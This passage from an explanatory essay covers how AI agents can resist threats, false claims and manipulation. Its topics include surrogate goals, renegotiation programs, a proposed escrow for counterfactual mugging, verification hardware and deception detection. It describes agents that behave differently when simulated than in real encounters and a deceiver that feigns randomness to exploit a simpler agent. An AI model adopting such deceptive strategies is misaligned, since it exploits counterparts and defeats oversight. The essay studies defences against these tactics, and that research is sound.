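The ranking of the two best methods is less certain than their lead over the simple prompt. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and in the three-step method it refused to translate many of the threats, which left responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are also several generations behind the models of late 2026, which may follow a simple prompt much better. The experiment also didn't include a threatener who could choose what to threaten, so it tested whether agents can respond in the right way but not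 whether anyone would switch to threatening to burn money.

### Threats with no obvious equivalent

The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business could also answer negative advertisements with positive ones. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, the equivalent response is unclear, since there is no damage to repair. The researchers also leave open what to do when a threat affects a third party. The advertisements might involve Bob's suppliers, who wouldn't care if Alice burned her money.

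Baumann describes a related problem with families. A death threat against one person puts pressure on all her relatives. If each relative has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one surrogate goal pressures only one person, so the extortionist may threaten her life instead. But if people who share only some of their original goals all adopt the same surrogate goal, each may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted someone else. Baumann suggests giving agents with similar original goals similar surrogate goals, but doesn't know how independent agents would agree on which surrogate goals to adopt.

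### When both sides would adopt such a scheme

A change that benefits everyone can fail if each side fears that agreeing to it will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem for programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants choose a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's owner and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant may insist on its owner's favorite slot because it expects the other to yield.

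A *renegotiation program* makes the same demand as before. But if that demand clashes with another renegotiation program's, and both propose the same better outcome, such as slot 3, they take that outcome instead. Against any other program, it acts as it would have anyway. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player always has some renegotiation program it can switch to without expecting to do worse, provided it is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

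The players could still propose different improvements and clash again. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and pick from the overlap. Under similar assumptions, each player then gets at least what it would get from its least favorite efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For the meeting, that minimum is 1 each, the same as a player would get by giving in completely. Offering this much is safe because it doesn't reward the other side for holding out, but no higher payoff is guaranteed.

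DiGiovanni questions several of these assumptions in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. The proofs assume that both sides commit at the same time, but in practice one might commit first to influence the other. The program that names sets of outcomes also offers its fallback unconditionally, which others could exploit, although a conditional offer would probably fix this. Finally, an AI might demand more if it expects conflict to do little harm, such as 60% of a resource instead of 50%, so others may agree to the scheme only if joining it doesn't raise anyone's demands.

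That may make the timing of a surrogate goal important. An agent that settles its demands before adopting the goal doesn't yet care about surrogate threats, so it may ask for too much, while adopting the goal first gives it a reason to be careful. The agenda therefore raises the possibility that surrogate goals work only when agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. The 2024 results also require each side to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, because otherwise it can't tell whether its own willingness to compromise has made the other side greedier.

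## Requiring proof before acting on a claim

A *verification requirement* is a rule that the agent acts on a claim only if it gets evidence that would be hard to fake. A claim like Omega's is difficult to verify because it concerns a branch that did not happen, so no evidence can show directly that the agent would have received $10,000 on heads. The agent can only check the process that would have led to the payment: whether someone tossed a fair coin, whether the claimant was bound to pay, and whether the claimant could predict what the agent would do.

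### An escrow for counterfactual mugging

The following design, which is not from the literature, makes most of that process checkable. It uses an *escrow*, a third party or program that holds money and pays it out under a published rule.

1. The claimant deposits $10,000.
2. The claimant picks a bit (0 or 1) and writes down a forecast, either "will pay" or "will refuse". It seals both cryptographically, so that it can't change them and nobody else can read them yet.
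3. The agent's owner publishes a random bit.
4. The claimant opens the seals. If the two bits differ, the toss counts as heads, and if they match, it counts as tails.
5. On heads, the escrow pays the agent $10,000 if the forecast was "will pay". Otherwise the claimant gets the deposit back.
6. On tails, the agent pays the claimant $100, but only if the forecast was "will pay".

The toss is fair as long as one of the two bits is random, because neither side knows the other's bit when it chooses its own. A claimant that dislikes the result might refuse to open the seals, so the rule has to treat a missing bit as heads and a missing forecast as "will pay".

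| Part of the design | Lie it prevents | Lie it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Joint random bit | There was no toss, or the coin was biased | The claimant would have paid on heads |
| Deposit and published rule | The claimant would have paid on heads, when it had no money or no intention of paying | After heads, the claimant says it had forecast a refusal |
| Sealed forecast | The claimant changes its forecast after seeing the coin | The forecast came from real prediction |

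Without the sealed forecast, a claimant could announce "will refuse" after every heads and "will pay" after every tails. It would recover its deposit every time and average $50 per toss from an agent that pays, even though the coin and the money were real. With the seal, the claimant must use the same forecast for both results. Writing "will refuse" earns it nothing, and writing "will pay" risks $10,000 for a chance at $100.

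The claimant could still lie about prediction by writing "will pay" for everyone without predicting anything. The agent would then win the $10,000 on heads whatever its policy, so refusing would be worth $5,000 on average and paying only $4,950. A swindler has no reason to run this game, because it loses money. But a company that already planned to give away prizes for publicity could add a false claim about prediction and collect $100 from every agent that lost the toss. This would exploit those agents, since a policy of refusing would have prevented the loss.

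The predictor doesn't have to be good for paying to be worthwhile. If it is right with probability *p* about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy when

4,950*p* > 5,000(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above about 50.3%. In mechanical blackmail, where a wrong forecast is far more costly to a refuser, refusing required an accuracy of about 99.9%.

Even modest accuracy is hard to establish from the games. After heads, nobody sees whether the agent would have paid, and a claimant that always writes "will pay" will usually be right if most agents pay. In a better test, an independent tester would randomly make each of 20 programs a payer or a refuser, and the claimant would have to classify them. Someone guessing would get at least 18 right only about once in 5,000 attempts. But passing this test doesn't show that the claimant used its ability on this agent.

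The escrow could avoid relying on the claimant's ability by running a copy of the agent, showing it the request it would receive after tails, and recording its answer as the forecast. The copy must not be able to tell that it is being tested. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) face the same problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, where programs simulate each other. They hide from each program how deep in the chain of simulations it is, because a program that knew its depth could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real encounter.

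If the claimant can reach the agent before the toss, a simpler solution is for the agent to deposit its own $100 and for the escrow to settle both sides. The game then becomes an ordinary bet worth $4,950, which an updateful agent would also accept, and nobody has to predict anything. Prediction matters only when the agent first hears of the game after the toss, as in Nesov's original problem. In that case, the owner's bit could come from a public source of random numbers that the claimant can't influence, and the agent could check the dated records afterward.

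### What the tools can prove

The least demanding requirement is that claimants prove who they are. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognizes. The owner of a deceived agent can then seek compensation, and a liar can't easily come back under a new name. But a signature proves who made a claim, not that the claim is true, and attackers can steal digital identities. An agent's own ID may also help them pick out valuable targets.

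Certifiers may also issue certificates without checking anything. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, so an agent that relied on the certificate would have done better to treat it as a warning.

The escrow design uses cryptographic commitments as seals. The claimant adds a long random string to its message and publishes a hash, a short fingerprint of the two together. When the claimant later reveals the message and the string, anyone can recompute the hash to verify that the message hasn't changed. This check doesn't show that the message is true, or that the claimant sealed only one. A claimant could seal "will pay" and "will refuse" separately and open whichever suited it, so the escrow should accept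 only one sealed forecast per game.

Coins raise the same problem, because a claimant that secretly tosses ten of them can probably show the agent a genuine tails. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and show only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by hiding results, the sender always does worse than if it could rule out selective reporting. Honest claimants may therefore benefit from a rule that ties each toss to its own deposit.

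A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, can act as the escrow. The agent can read the contract before relying on it, and the claimant can take the deposit back only as the program allows. This works for the coin game because the bits, the forecast and the money are all digital. A contract can't verify that a driver took someone to the city unless it has a reliable source of information about the physical world. Chan and colleagues also point out that a user can escape a commitment built into an agent's weights by shutting the agent down, which is a reason to prefer a deposit to a promise.

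Another proposal is to make payments reversible. Two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the transaction is undone if an independent party finds that one agent manipulated the other. The agents would then have less to verify before acting. But users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect to get their money back.

Another tool is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists three guarantees: outsiders can't read the data inside, can't alter the program while it runs, and can get cryptographic evidence of which program is running. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, this protection slows computation by no more than 7%. But researchers have broken into such environments indirectly, for example by studying the timing of memory access. Proof that a certain forecasting program ran also doesn't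 show that it forecasts well or that its inputs were true.

The same hardware can prove that a program has deleted something. Schlegel and Sun use this to solve a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An AI agent could inspect the information inside the protected environment, which would erase it if there was no sale. In the escrow design, the environment could run the copy of the agent and then erase it, so the claimant would never have a copy to practice threats on.

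### Showing code without giving everything away

Disclosing source code could in principle prove more than any of these tools, because it shows what the other party would do even in cases that never arise. But it can also reveal secrets that an adversary could use. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries in a dispute over territory. One of them could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. That country may therefore refuse inspection and end up fighting.

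Their solution is for each side to submit a program that reveals private information only if the other side's program will reveal its own and keep to the agreed outcome. Otherwise the program reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that any achievable outcome can be stable under such programs if each player expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes every outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off.

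Programs that check each other could go on doing so forever. In the version DiGiovanni and Clifton work out, each program therefore cooperates without checking with a small probability ε. An adversary can exploit this, but it gains at most

*u* × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

The harder problem is proving that the disclosed code is the code that controls the agent. Reading the code may also expose the agent's private information before the program has decided whether to reveal it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what their programs decide to do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out other information that the other side refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. They acknowledge that human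 institutions and AI systems are not yet transparent enough for this, and that separately trained neural networks may be unable to understand each other's commitments.

### Detecting manipulation without understanding it

An agent that can't get proof may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple agent a way to detect manipulation by an opponent too sophisticated for it to model. The main test is a 12-round ultimatum game in which a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money each round. The receiver assumes that the sender either makes random offers or is selfish and wants to keep as much as possible. It rejects low offers from a sender it thinks is selfish, to get higher ones, but accepts any offer from a sender it thinks is random, because rejection wouldn't affect later offers.

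A more sophisticated sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a simple selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then makes low offers. A random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers, so the low ones never change the receiver's belief that the sender is random. The sophisticated sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected. A policy-honoring agent has the same weakness, since it too gives in to opponents that can't respond to its policy.

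The defense runs two checks on each kind of sender the receiver knows about. The first is whether the offers look typical of that kind. The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from such a sender and compares how much a standard compression program shrinks them and the real sequence. Repetitive offers, for example, compress too well to be random. The second is whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range it would expect from that kind of sender. Once every known kind has failed at least one check, the receiver concludes that it faces something outside its model and rejects all further offers. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it instead plays to limit its worst possible outcome.

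The threat of rejection is enough to change the deceiver's behavior, even if the receiver doesn't know what the deceiver is planning. Some settings of the defense cut the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know exactly how the defense worked, and it responded by varying its offers and paying just enough to stay within the limits, until this was no longer profitable. The best settings roughly doubled the receiver's earnings against a deceiver willing to accept a small profit. Against one that needed to keep more than half the money, most settings triggered the punishment so early that both sides did badly.

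False alarms were a serious problem. With an honest random sender, the receiver would have gotten about 0.5 per round, but false alarms reduced this to about 0.4 even at the loosest settings and ended nearly every game at the strictest. An adversary could also behave normally until the last round and then betray the receiver. A single claim like Omega's has no earlier behavior to check, so the method is more useful for noticing that a thousand requests have produced no payouts than for judging one stranger.

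### What a verification requirement costs

An agent that requires proof before acting loses genuine deals that nobody can prove. The driver in the desert has only her skill at detecting lies to judge the hitchhiker's promise. If she insisted on an escrow, she would leave the hitchhiker to die and give up $1,000.

How much this matters depends on what the agent would otherwise do. When a lie costs $10, paying strangers at random can preserve up to 10% of the $4,950 that each honest toss offers. A strict requirement therefore does better if more than 10% of honest claimants can prove their claims and false proof costs at least $100. Combining the two policies does better still. If 30% can prove their claims, an agent that always pays them and pays the rest just under 10% of the time earns up to

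0.3 × $4,950 + 0.7 × $495 = $1,831.50

per honest toss, before the cost of verification. Under the strict requirement alone, it would earn $1,485.

Verification also makes threats more believable. The victim of mechanical blackmail might doubt that the blackmailer's program is unstoppable, but protected hardware could prove which program is running, and a smart contract could destroy the blackmailer's own deposit if she released the victim without payment. An agent that acted on every proven claim would give in to these threats. Agents need a separate policy for threats, because proof that a threat is genuine doesn't show that paying is wise. An agent can use the same tools to prove its policy of refusal, so the tools may favor whichever side publishes its commitment first.

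Provable forgetting also has mixed effects. Schlegel and Sun note that a bargainer who forgets past offers can't keep up threats that depend on reputation. But forgetting can help a seller with no competitors. Buyers normally wait because they expect the seller to lower its price once the keenest buyers have bought. A seller that can prove it will forget who bought may be able to keep the price high.

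An agent could also refuse to look at evidence of a threat. If everyone knows that its mail filter deletes blackmail letters unread, a blackmailer gains nothing by writing, however well she could prove her threat. The filter is most useful to an updateful agent, which would pay if it read the letter. A policy-honoring agent can read the letter, use any information in it, and still refuse to pay. The filter might also delete a bank's warning about an unpaid mortgage. If the blackmailer doesn't know about the filter, or has already started her program, the filter only deprives the agent of the chance to limit the damage.

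### What developers tell their models to do

Language models usually have none of this proof and must still decide how to treat what people tell them. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) advises Claude models to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. It should grant some other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could result. The 1% threshold for paying Omega follows from the same reasoning. A model doesn't need to be updateless to reason this way, because it is uncertain who is writing to it in the branch that happened.

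Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and to scrutinize requests to loosen its restrictions more than requests to be more careful. This makes sense because a false request for caution usually does less damage. When another AI agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved the action. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially if the action is harmful or irreversible.

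OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command", in which an instruction's authority depends on where it comes from. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user does not gain the developer's authority merely by claiming to be the developer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

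Rules about authority stop a stranger from giving orders in someone else's name. They do less against a stranger who only describes a coin toss, because the model still has to judge whether the story is true and whether it gives a reason to pay.

Models also don't follow their developers' rules reliably. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its main analysis compared each company's models with that company's own guidelines, using a model from the same company as judge, and found significant and consistent discrepancies. The models are now more than a year old, but an owner with money at stake still has reason to enforce a verification requirement outside the model, such as by having the payment system refuse transfers that lack the required proof.
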